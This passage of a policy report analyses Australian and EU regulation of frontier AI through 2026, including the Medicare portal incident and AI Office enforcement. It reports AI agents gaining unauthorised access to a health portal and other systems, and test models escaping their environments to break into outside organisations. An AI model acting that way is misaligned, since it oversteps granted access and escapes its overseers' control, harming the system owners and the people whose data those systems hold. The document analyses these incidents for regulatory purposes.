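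### The abandoned bill

Labor published a draft bill in June 2023 and introduced a revised one in September 2024. Platforms would have had to publish their assessments of the risks from misinformation and their policies for dealing with it. ACMA could have demanded records, approved and enforced industry codes, and imposed a standard where a code was missing or inadequate. A company that breached a standard could have been fined up to 5% of its global turnover.

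The bill defined misinformation as content that was reasonably verifiable as false, misleading or deceptive, and reasonably likely to cause or contribute to serious harm. Serious harm included harm to elections and public health. The bill exempted satire and professional journalism. ACMA generally could not have ordered a company to remove a particular post, and the government relied heavily on this point when critics accused it of censorship.

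The answer did not address the strongest version of the objection, which critics later raised against the duty of care too. If a company risks a large fine for leaving content up but not for taking it down, it has a reason to remove anything doubtful, even if ACMA never orders it to. Critics also asked who would verify what was false when experts disagreed, and why a newspaper should be free to publish something that a member of the public could not safely repeat.

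The 2023 draft drew more than 20,000 submissions and comments, many of them hostile. The Coalition, which had promised similar powers when it was in government, campaigned against the bill on free speech grounds, as did several independent and minor-party senators. The Greens opposed it because they disliked its exemption for large media companies and thought it left too much to the platforms. The bill passed the House of Representatives in early November 2024, but Labor lacked a majority in the Senate. On 24 November the communications minister, Michelle Rowland, abandoned it, saying there was no way to get it through.

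Free speech was the main reason the backstop failed. The Coalition's support in 2022 had made a law look likely whoever won the election, and when it withdrew that support, the threat of legislation had almost no credibility. Online safety codes about child abuse material had also faced objections, over privacy, but no major party had turned against the regulator's power to write standards as a result.

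### What the signatories did next

The code continued after the bill failed. The remaining signatories published another round of reports in 2025, and Meta kept paying outside fact-checkers in Australia after it began ending its US fact-checking programme that January. This is fair evidence that a voluntary code can survive without a backstop. Companies already had staff to write the reports, and withdrawing would have attracted attention.

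The companies' reports are weaker evidence that the code reduced misinformation. Publishing a report is among the code's least demanding requirements, and each company largely decides what to measure. ACMA found the reports inadequate while it still hoped for legal powers, and it never got the power to check them.

In 2025 DIGI also opened a review of whether the code should still cover misinformation, as opposed to deliberate disinformation, saying the subject had become politically contentious. The industry had widened its code while a law was pending, and it considered narrowing it after the law failed. Donald Trump's return to office in the same months may have influenced the companies more than anything in Canberra did. The duty of care that Parliament passed in November 2026 probably does not restore the missing backstop, since the draft was unlikely to cover risks to elections, according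 to the commentary from the University of Technology Sydney.

### Withholding an AI model from one country

AI developers already release products in some countries before others. Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but kept it out of the European Union until July, while Ireland's data protection regulator asked questions about privacy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy that spring after the privacy regulator objected. It restored access about four weeks later, after making the fairly small concessions of clarifying its privacy notices and asking users about their ages.

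Rather than leave Australia, a developer facing a safety standard there could keep selling its older models and hold back only the newest, much as Meta could drop news and keep Facebook. To use invented figures, suppose the developer earns A$200 million a year from Australian customers, and a fifth of them would switch to a competitor if they had to wait six months for the new model. Waiting would cost it about A$20 million in lost revenue, a tenth of what it would lose in a year by leaving. If complying with the standard would cost more than A$20 million per release, the developer would rather wait, however severe the penalties for breaking the standard.

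Australian customers would suffer too, because they would have to compete with foreign firms that had the better model. They would blame the government as well as the developer. Competition between developers reduces this pressure on the government, as Microsoft's offer of Bing did in 2021. Several companies now sell models of similar ability, so Australia could manage if one of them withdrew. It could not easily replace them all, which it might have to do if every developer found the standard too expensive.

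To remedy this, Australia could follow the example of the new charge on platforms and apply its safety duties to any frontier developer that sells anything there, covering all of that developer's models, including those not yet released in Australia. A developer could then no longer avoid the duties by holding back its newest model, and would have to comply or give up its whole Australian business. However, an Australian regulator would find it harder to inspect a model that nobody in the country could use, and developers could ask the US government for help, as Meta has.

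Copying the charge itself would be a mistake. Publishers wanted money, so they are satisfied if a platform pays the charge instead of signing deals. But a developer that paid a charge instead of testing its model would leave the danger unchanged.

The disinformation bill's failure should worry a government less if its AI code covers testing for biological weapons, protecting model weights and reporting accidents, because these duties do not require anyone to decide which political claims are true. A code that also set rules for how chatbots discuss elections or vaccines would invite the objection that defeated the bill. The Coalition's conduct supports keeping safety duties separate from rules on what chatbots say. Less than two years after it helped defeat the bill, it voted for the charge on many of the same companies and pressed successfully for the higher rate of 2.75%, according to *Coalition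 secures stronger deal for Australian journalism*, a statement by Coalition senator Sarah Henderson.

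## Australia's plans for frontier AI duties from 2024 to 2026

The Australian government has twice threatened frontier AI developers with binding rules. It proposed the first set in September 2024 and dropped it in December 2025. It promised the second in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health portal. Ministers do not expect to introduce a bill until 2027, so for now companies can judge the threat only by the government's statements and the fact that it dropped its first proposal.

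### The ten guardrails

Ed Husic, then the industry minister, published a voluntary standard and a proposals paper for a compulsory one on the same day. The Voluntary AI Safety Standard set out ten practices, called guardrails, for organisations to adopt. These included making someone accountable for their AI systems, testing and monitoring those systems, ensuring that people could intervene, and keeping records. The proposals would have made almost the same ten practices mandatory in "high-risk settings". The main difference was the tenth guardrail, which in the compulsory version required an assessment of whether the organisation had complied with the others. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) allowed four weeks for comments, until 4 October.

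The paper proposed to treat most AI systems as high-risk only when they were used for something risky, such as choosing whom to hire. It would have treated advanced general-purpose models as high-risk whatever their use, because nobody can foresee everything people will do with them. Frontier developers would therefore have been subject to all ten guardrails, although none set a level of capability at which a company had to stop.

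The government never decided whether to put the guardrails into existing laws, a new framework law or a single AI act. Husic lost his post after the May 2025 election. That August the Productivity Commission, which advises on economic policy, urged the government to pause the plan until it had looked for gaps in existing law. In October the government condensed the voluntary standard into the Guidance for AI Adoption. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) lists the guidance among the measures Australia chose in place of a comprehensive AI law.

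The National AI Plan of December 2025 ended the guardrails proposal. The government would rely on existing law and "introduce targeted laws where needed", according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. It would also set up an AI Safety Institute to carry out technical assessments and publish research. Ayres (2025), Husic's successor, had announced the institute in November.

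Charlton defended this choice in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech he gave as assistant minister for technology in mid-2026. He argued that regulators of medicines, workplaces and consumer products already understood their fields and could act sooner than a new body, which he said meant "faster rules", not fewer. The argument works well for an unsafe medical device, which has a regulator, but not for a model that deceives its developer or helps someone make a biological weapon, because no existing Australian regulator was responsible for those risks. Charlton also said that frontier risks needed different institutions from everyday risks, but the one he offered, the AI Safety Institute, could only test models and could not compel developers to do anything.

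### From data centres to model safety

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed course on 15 July 2026, promising mandatory Australian Standards for AI, with legislation early in 2027, in a speech at the University of Sydney titled *AI in Australia's interests*. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called this a significant shift, but the standards he described were mostly about data centres and copyright. Large data centres would have to put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out, and companies could not train models on Australian books, music or news without giving the creator control. The speech included no duty to test models for dangerous capabilities.

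Five days later the government published a list of AI safety priorities, including the duty of care for online services, privacy reform and safety at work. Henry Fraser, of Queensland University of Technology's law school, replied that most of these were old initiatives the government had neglected for months or years, and that they didn't fit well under the heading of AI safety. In August, state and federal leaders agreed to create national AI laws, and Albanese, in *Press conference*, again talked mainly about water, power prices and the location of data centres.

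The government added frontier safety to the plan in September, when it opened a public consultation on the standards. On 18 September the journalist cmwlsn (2026) wrote in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* of being "pleasantly surprised" that the consultation included safety arrangements for frontier models, since experts had been asking for them with little response. The public did not yet know that OpenAI had emailed the government about its agent eight days earlier. The email may have prompted the new arrangements, or officials may already have drafted them.

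### The Medicare portal

White reports in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* that on 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching health statistics gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal linked to Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the responsible department by email on 10 September, 84 days later. Albanese publicly disclosed the incident two weeks after that, at the United Nations in New York.

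The agent also reached three other systems, and OpenAI had known about the incident since August, according to Guardian reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). OpenAI said the access was unintentional and apologised on 29 September, saying it should have responded better. Albanese said there was no sign that the agent had obtained anyone's personal details. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show worries within the government and delays in its own response.

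No law specifically required a developer to report such an incident to the Australian government, so the case shows how one leading company behaved when reporting was voluntary. During the 84 days, OpenAI took until August to learn what its agent had done, then several more weeks to tell Australia. A duty to notify quickly would shorten only the second delay, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Shortening the first would require better monitoring of agents, which is harder to write into law and to check.

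The government commissioned a rapid review of its own arrangements and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. One was to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, within a set time. Another was to explore legal protection for developers that disclose incidents and near misses. The model is an existing rule that agencies helping a company through a cyberattack generally cannot punish it using information it gave them.

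The review also asked officials to consider criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of regulation and a new offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Computer crime laws usually require a person who knew or intended that the access was unauthorised, and an AI agent acting on its own may leave no such person to charge. Australia's existing offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery avoids this difficulty by giving a company a defence if it proves it had adequate procedures. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reported that no other country had legislated liability for AI developers on these terms.

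These recommendations conflict. A company that fears prosecution has a reason to say as little as possible about a near miss, so the protection for disclosures would have to be strong. But if the protection is too strong, a careless company could escape punishment by reporting promptly. Outsiders can't check whether the recommendations match what went wrong, because the government has not published the full review. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

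### The duties announced in November 2026

On the same day, the government said it would legislate safety and security duties for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia and create a regulator to enforce them, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Several of the six duties resemble promises many of the same companies made in Seoul in 2024.

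| Proposed duty | Nearest Seoul promise | What the law will have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Keep security controls through development and deployment | Invest in protecting unreleased model weights | How strong the controls must be |
| Identify and manage serious risks | Set thresholds and stay below them | Which risks count, and who sets the thresholds |
| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | None as specific | The deadline, and whether near misses count |
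| Allow independent evaluation of models | Use internal and external testing | How much access evaluators get, and whether they finish before release |
| Maintain and publish a safety framework | The same | Whether the regulator can reject a weak one |
| Respond to updated standards and rules | None | Who writes the updates |

The list follows the advice of Schuett and colleagues quite closely, starting with broad duties and adding more detailed rules as practice settles. It is also mostly meta-regulation, because each developer would still write its own framework. How much the duties add depends on the right-hand column. For instance, if the regulator can't reject a weak framework, the fifth duty will mainly affect companies that have been slow to publish one, such as Mistral and Zhipu.

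The regulator could impose "significant" penalties, but the government has not given an amount. It has also not settled the criminal offences or said exactly which developers would count as frontier companies. When a reporter asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws, Albanese did not answer directly. Ministers plan to introduce the bill early in 2027. If Parliament passed it by mid-2027 and gave companies 12 months to prepare, as the draft duty of care did, the duties would start in mid-2028. Several generations of models will have come out by then. Australia's next election is also due in 2028.

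The plan also lacks the bargain behind Australia's online safety codes. Nothing in the November announcement suggests that developers could avoid the new law by behaving well before it passes, and the same is true of Labour's promise in Britain.

### Whether developers changed their behaviour

There is no evidence that any frontier developer changed its safety practices because Australia proposed the guardrails, dropped them or promised new duties. Google DeepMind and xAI loosened parts of their frameworks in 2025, while the government was still proposing the guardrails. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026, two months after the government had abandoned the guardrails. In both periods, companies faced larger influences than Australia's plans, including competition and the approach of American and European rules.

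OpenAI's delay in reporting is no clearer as evidence. The company learned of the incident after Albanese's July speech, but the speech had not mentioned reporting, so there was no relevant threat to respond to. Its apologies, including one by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary inquiry, came after the incident was public, and the bad publicity explains them more easily. The November announcement is less than a month old, so it is too early to judge its effect.

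Dropping the guardrails may still have made the government's new threat to legislate less credible. A company estimating the chance of an Australian AI law (p in the earlier model) now knows that the government published a detailed proposal and abandoned it 15 months later. But the same government has also banned children under 16 from social media, charged platforms that do not pay for news, and passed the duty of care, all over the objections of large American companies. Developers should probably take the new threat more seriously than the dropped guardrails alone would suggest.

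The Medicare incident also gave ministers an example, which they lacked in 2025, of a harm, or at least an intrusion, that any voter can understand. That should make Parker's compliance trap easier to avoid. The incident was mild, so the government could legislate before a disaster happens.

### What Australia can offer or withhold

Australia produces less than 2% of the world's economic output, so a developer would lose little revenue by leaving. In the earlier model, this means Australia can only make developers accept rules that cost them little. Companies that already publish frameworks and report incidents under American or European law could meet much of the Australian list with the same documents and staff. They would have little reason to leave over those duties, but they would also have little to change. Independent evaluation and the possible criminal offence could cost them more,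 and are the parts most likely to meet resistance.

Albanese thinks the country has a stronger source of bargaining power in its land and energy, which companies need for data centres. He argued in July that governments must set the terms now because they cannot reopen negotiations once companies have built whatever they want. That is plainly right for a data centre's location and grid connection, but the opposite may be true for duties on models. Before a company builds, it can take its money to another country. After it has spent billions on a site it cannot move, the government can demand more, which economists call the obsolescing bargain. Companies know this and will ask for assurances before they invest.

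A data centre also gives Australia leverage over a developer only if the law links the data centre to the developer's safety duties. A developer could stop selling its models to Australians and keep using computers in Australia to serve customers elsewhere. Many developers rent their computing power, in which case the data centre's owner has the most to lose. The government could close both gaps by making compliance with the safety duties a condition of training or running frontier models in Australian data centres. PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), the consultation paper from the prime minister's department, proposes conditions for AI training and argues that having it done in Australia will benefit the country's security and safety. Inspectors would find it easier to visit a company's operations in Australia than overseas.

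According to Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points* (2026), the July speech signalled that safety would become a condition of selling in Australia. The Medicare incident shows a limit of this approach. An agent running anywhere in the world can reach an Australian website, so excluding a developer's products would punish the developer but not keep its agents out. "Operating in Australia" will therefore need a careful definition, preferably one that covers models a company uses only internally.

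The largest external threat to the plan is American pressure, which the duty of care and the news charge have already attracted. Albanese has said that Australia will consult its trading partners on the AI standards, which gives Washington an opening to weaken them. One commentary in The Nightly's *Albanese announces AI Office and national standards* compared his task to Sisyphus's and said that no Western government had yet found an effective way to contain big technology companies. The commentary was about the July plan, which tried to cover copyright, jobs and the environment as well as safety. Australia could defend the November duties more easily in a trade argument because some American laws already require similar things of the same companies.

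Albanese also hopes others will follow Australia. He told his Sydney audience that more than 20 countries had adopted or were adopting age limits for social media after Australia did. On frontier AI, however, Australia is following the European Union and several American states.

### Who would check the models

Officials told Information Age that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent evaluations (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Charlton said the institute began testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. Its staff include people who have worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind, and agreements signed in May 2026 give it access to British and Canadian testing methods. It is also studying how agents from many companies interact, and how people can oversee AI systems more capable than themselves.

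It is still very small. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, compared the institute's budget with those of its counterparts.

| Institute | Budget | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$29.4 million over four years | A$7.4 million |
| Canada | About A$50 million over five years | A$10 million |
| Singapore | About A$11 million a year | A$11 million |
| United Kingdom | About A$460 million in the 2025 spending review | Not given |

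OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, which is more than the Australian institute's annual budget every three hours. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because most of a developer's spending goes on computing power that an evaluator doesn't need. But salaries are a problem for the institute, which has to hire from the same small group of people as the developers.

That budget predates the new duties. It might pay for a team to check whether a developer's own tests were sensible, but it is unlikely to pay for one to repeat those tests on every major model. Australia could save money by accepting evaluations from the British institute, but Britain cannot compel developers to hand over their models either, so using its evaluations would not replace a legal right to demand access.

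The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provided for people to do this work. It wanted the government to set minimum qualifications for anyone who tests high-risk models or investigates serious incidents. In November, the eSafety Commissioner called for powers to inspect AI systems, which would let officials check a company's answers. Australia's experience with online safety supports both requests. eSafety was able to write two standards, slowly, for services it understood fairly well, and specialist organisations could supply it with lists of known abuse images, but nobody can supply a comparable list of the ways a new model might fail.

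Independence may also be a problem. The institute sits inside the industry department, which exists partly to help the industry grow. According to PM&C's *Office of AI* (2026) page, the office designing the standards is also meant to "unlock AI training in Australia". Ayres and Braithwaite's warning about capture applies here before the regulator exists, because officials who are trying to attract a company's investment will find it awkward to write strict rules for it. The government plans to put enforcement in a separate regulator, but this reduces the problem only if the law that reaches the regulator is strong enough to enforce.

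### Too late or too much

Critics who want regulation complain of what Fraser called a record of delay, reactivity and fragmentation. The events of 2026 support them. In mid-year a minister argued that AI safety belonged with existing regulators, but by November the government wanted a new regulator. It acted on incident reporting only after an incident. A company that sells a general assistant may soon answer to eSafety for how the assistant interacts with children and to the new regulator for whether it is dangerous. The institute would test the assistant, and a third office would write the standards. Some of this division makes sense, since judging a companion chatbot takes different skills from judging a cyberattack. But X Corp's case showed how much a company can gain from an unclear boundary between two sets of rules, and the new bill will create another unclear boundary.

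The government partly shares the fear that rules will drive investment away. Albanese warned in July that trying to legislate for every risk could mean Australia "missing out on investment altogether", and the consultation paper says that the country cannot afford to forgo data centres. Charlton responds that Australians distrust AI so much that safety rules will help companies win customers. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but a single developer still saves money if it leaves the work of earning trust to its rivals.

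Most of the six duties seem unlikely to deter investment. A company choosing where to put a data centre worth billions will care about power, planning approval and whether it can legally train on copyrighted work. Notifying a regulator about an incident costs very little by comparison, and a developer that sells in Australia would presumably owe that duty wherever it built the data centre. Criminal liability is a better reason to hesitate, especially for executives who would have to work in the country. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants executives to face it because he thinks it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough.

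## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

European law already contains most of the duties that Australia plans for frontier developers. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required them to assess and reduce the most serious risks from their models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to penalise those that don't. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, but developers that don't sign it must still meet the duties.

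### Binding duties and a voluntary code

Article 53 of the Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The company must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which normally include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, partly by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

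Article 56 of the Act leaves it to a code of practice to specify how much testing is enough and exactly which dangers a company has to look for. A company that signs the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while one that does not sign must satisfy the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Only a formal European technical standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, so signing is not quite a safe harbour.

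As passed in 2024, Article 56 also contained a backstop. If the code was not ready by 2 August 2025, or if the Commission's AI Office judged it inadequate, the Commission could set common rules for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

| | Australia's online safety codes | The EU's code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the code | Industry associations | Independent experts chosen by the AI Office |
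| Whom it binds | Every company in a section of the industry, after registration | Nobody, although signatories promise to follow it |
| If there is no adequate code | The regulator can write a standard | The Commission can write common rules |
| Duties in the meantime | None from the missing code | Articles 53 and 55 in full |

Australian messaging companies avoided new duties for about a year by holding out against a code. Developers could not delay their duties by holding out against the European code, because the duties began on the same day for everyone. In the notation of the earlier model, p was already 1, and the remaining uncertainty was over q, the chance that anyone would catch a breach. The European design also leaves less room for free riding, since a company cannot escape its own duties by relying on its rivals to sign.

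### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation meant to simplify the rules. The delays it introduced mostly affect "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that helps choose whom to hire. The rules for these systems now start on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Omnibus also banned systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

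Frontier developers got no such delay. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide with the same title as the regulation, lists 11 changes and concludes that the regulation rolled back nothing already in force. The duties on general-purpose models had been in force for almost a year, and the Commission gained its power to enforce them on the original date.

The Omnibus expanded the AI Office's supervisory duties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the proposal made the Office the only supervisor of AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms. The Office will therefore have to supervise many ordinary products as well as the most dangerous models.

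In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed the delay for high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models then had some reason to expect a delay to their own rules. The EU did not postpone those rules, which makes its threats to developers more believable, but the delay for high-risk systems also shows that it will postpone AI rules when enough businesses complain.

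### Who wrote the code

The AI Office began drafting the code in September 2024 and invited nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, civil society groups and national officials. Thirteen independent experts led the work as chairs and vice-chairs. Yoshua Bengio, who had welcomed the Seoul commitments but also wanted regulation, chaired the group on technical measures against systemic risk. Developers attended separate workshops with the chairs and commented on three drafts. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the final text came out on 10 July.

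In Europe, the experts wrote the drafts and the companies criticised them, whereas in Australian co-regulation the companies did the drafting and the regulator
 responded with criticism. Having experts write the drafts avoids a first draft that suits only the industry. It also means that nobody in the industry had to agree to the text, so the Commission could have ended up with an excellent code that no leading developer would sign.

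### What the safety and security chapter requires

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third covers only models with systemic risk and contains ten commitments.

A signatory must write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework must define measurable levels of risk, mostly based on a model's capabilities, and state which levels are acceptable. The company may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a margin for error. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

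Every signatory has to examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also has to look for other systemic risks from its model. Its tests must draw out the model's full abilities. By the time it releases the model, it must send the AI Office a report on the tests and its reasons for releasing it.

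Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as a model that has already gone through the process, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. At a minimum, security measures must protect unreleased weights from criminals, other non-state outsiders, and company insiders.

The chapter sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harm. Under a five-day deadline, OpenAI could have reported to Australia about the Medicare portal weeks earlier.

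Most of this also appears in the Seoul commitments. The two main differences are that the AI Office receives documents that companies could previously keep private, and that a company has to explain changes to its framework to the Office, which can ask further questions. Each company still chooses its own levels of acceptable risk, which was the central weakness of the Seoul text. The public also learns less than the regulator, because a company need only publish a summary of its framework and reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

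### Whether the fallback power shaped the text

The timing is some evidence that the backstop hurried the drafting. The code missed its first deadline by ten weeks but was ready before 2 August 2025, when the Commission could have begun writing its own rules. The Commission and the national representatives on the AI Board declared the code adequate on 1 August.

But the duties also began on 2 August, which gave everyone involved another reason to finish. Companies wanted to know what the Commission expected of them, and the Commission wanted a document it could refer them to. Because the two dates were the same, their effects cannot be separated.

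There is little sign that the fallback made the code stricter. The list of compulsory systemic risks shrank from six kinds in the first draft, in November 2024, to four in the final code. Large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research are no longer separate categories, though companies must still consider both when they look for further risks. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested in March 2025, when the third draft made discrimination and similar risks optional.

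Some of the trimming was defensible, because methods for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen are better developed than methods for testing whether it will cause discrimination across a society, and other European laws already prohibit discrimination. Dropping automated research as a category looks less wise now. By October 2026 the Commission had called a special meeting of its expert advisers to discuss loss of control and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

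The voluntary design probably weakened the threat of common rules. The Commission needed the leading developers to sign to show that the code was a success, and the developers knew this. A company that disliked a draft could hint that it would not sign, an option Australian companies lacked because a registered code binds them anyway. Common rules would also have bound the developers, but the Commission would have had to write them with a small staff and get them past a committee of member states. It had good reason to prefer a somewhat weaker code that most of the industry would accept.

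The duties in Articles 53 and 55 seem to have mattered more than the fallback. Companies joined the drafting because the law would bind them whatever the code contained, and they wanted a say in what the law would mean in practice.

### Who signed and who refused

Twenty-six companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic also signed. Many of the other signatories were small businesses with no model near the frontier, so the safety chapter had no requirements for them.

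Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, names two exceptions among the large developers. Meta did not sign the code. Elon Musk's company, which had combined the AI developer xAI with the social network X, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

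Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went well beyond the Act (ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*). He was right that the code is more detailed, since the Act does not mention most of its specific procedures. That justifies complying in another way, which the law allows, but not doing less. Meta's refusal to sign the code is therefore weak evidence of how it tests its models.

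The Commission tries to make signing attractive by treating signatories better. Christoph notes that its guidelines promise them increased trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in greater detail. If C is the cost of following the code, A the cost of complying some other way and S the cost of the extra scrutiny, a company does better to sign when:

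C ≤ A + S

Suppose, with invented figures, that following the code costs a company 40 and complying in its own way costs 30. It will sign only if the extra scrutiny of non-signatories would cost it at least 10. A careful developer may find its own way more expensive than the code, because it would have to design its own procedures and defend them one by one. A careless developer will expect its own way to cost almost nothing if it thinks nobody will check. The incentive to sign is therefore weakest for the companies that most need it, unless the Commission actually examines those that refuse.

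### Signatories and the rest

No study has isolated the effect of signing. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, described earlier, gives a rough comparison. In mid-2026 the four companies in the index that had signed the whole code (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral) averaged 1.82 out of 4.3. Meta and the three Chinese companies, none of which was among the first signatories, averaged 0.89, and xAI scored 0.65.

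The difference almost certainly comes from which companies chose to sign. At the end of 2024, before the code existed, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had three of the four highest scores for keeping the White House commitments. Without them, the comparison would favour the companies that did not sign, because Mistral, a signatory, came last with 0.33, and Meta, which stayed out, scored four times as much.

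Signing the code did not stop some companies from loosening their promises. xAI published its weaker framework in August 2025, within weeks of agreeing to sign the safety chapter, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally about six months after it signed. Neither change necessarily breaks the code, which allows a company to rewrite its framework if the new version still meets the commitments and the company explains the change. The AI Office may have objected to such changes in private. But five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as European and American deadlines approached, which is the best sign that the law has had some effect. Signatories and non-signatories had the same reason to do this, since the duties applied to both.

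### The AI Office's pyramid

The Commission's enforcement powers have several levels, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. The table lists the powers in order of severity, along with their use up to 6 December 2026.

| Step | Source of the power | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Technical discussions with a company | Informal | Regular since 2025 |
| Request for documents and information | Article 91 | More than 30 companies in August 2026, with further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
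| Evaluation of a model, with access to it | Article 92 | No known use |
| Order to comply or reduce a risk | Article 93 | No known use |
| Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Article 101 | None |
| Order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Article 93 | None |

The enforcement steps do not follow a strict order. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer a request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so even the lower steps can lead to a penalty.

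Christoph describes two features that could be useful in the middle of the pyramid. First, the AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and can demand access to its source code, if the information it has is insufficient or its Scientific Panel of outside experts warns of a systemic risk. Second, when a company under investigation offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. eSafety used a similar power when it accepted an undertaking from Roblox.

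The maximum fine is large but unlikely to drive a developer out of Europe. Christoph puts it at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. For a developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would equal 15% of a year's European revenue. Australia's duty of care carries a higher percentage fine in a much smaller market, so the EU can be more confident that a developer will pay rather than leave.

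By the same calculation, a company that thinks it has a one-in-five chance of being caught faces an expected loss of 0.6% of its turnover, and might accept that to release a model two months before its competitors. An order to withdraw the model from the European market would be a stronger deterrent.

### From first requests to possible investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions about Article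 55. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative until then.

Not every developer received a request. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as explaining that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some developers, whom she did not name. Treating cooperative companies more gently is consistent with the pyramid, but the developers in closest contact with the Office may also be those with the most dangerous models.

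In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to press reports cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October. Virkkunen said that the Office was asking developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitored the use of their models.

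In November, the Commission asked the two companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

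The AI Office has moved quickly but is still on the second step. The first two companies to receive special attention had both signed the code. That is reasonable, since they had the incidents, but it does little to persuade Meta that refusing to sign brings heavier scrutiny. Borak also mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models, but the press reports of later questions name only OpenAI and Anthropic.

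A formal investigation may take a long time. Christoph compares the AI Office's position with the early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months of the law taking effect, and fined it €120 million in December 2025, almost two years after opening the case. A case against OpenAI or Anthropic that began in December 2026 and took as long would end in late 2028.

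### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

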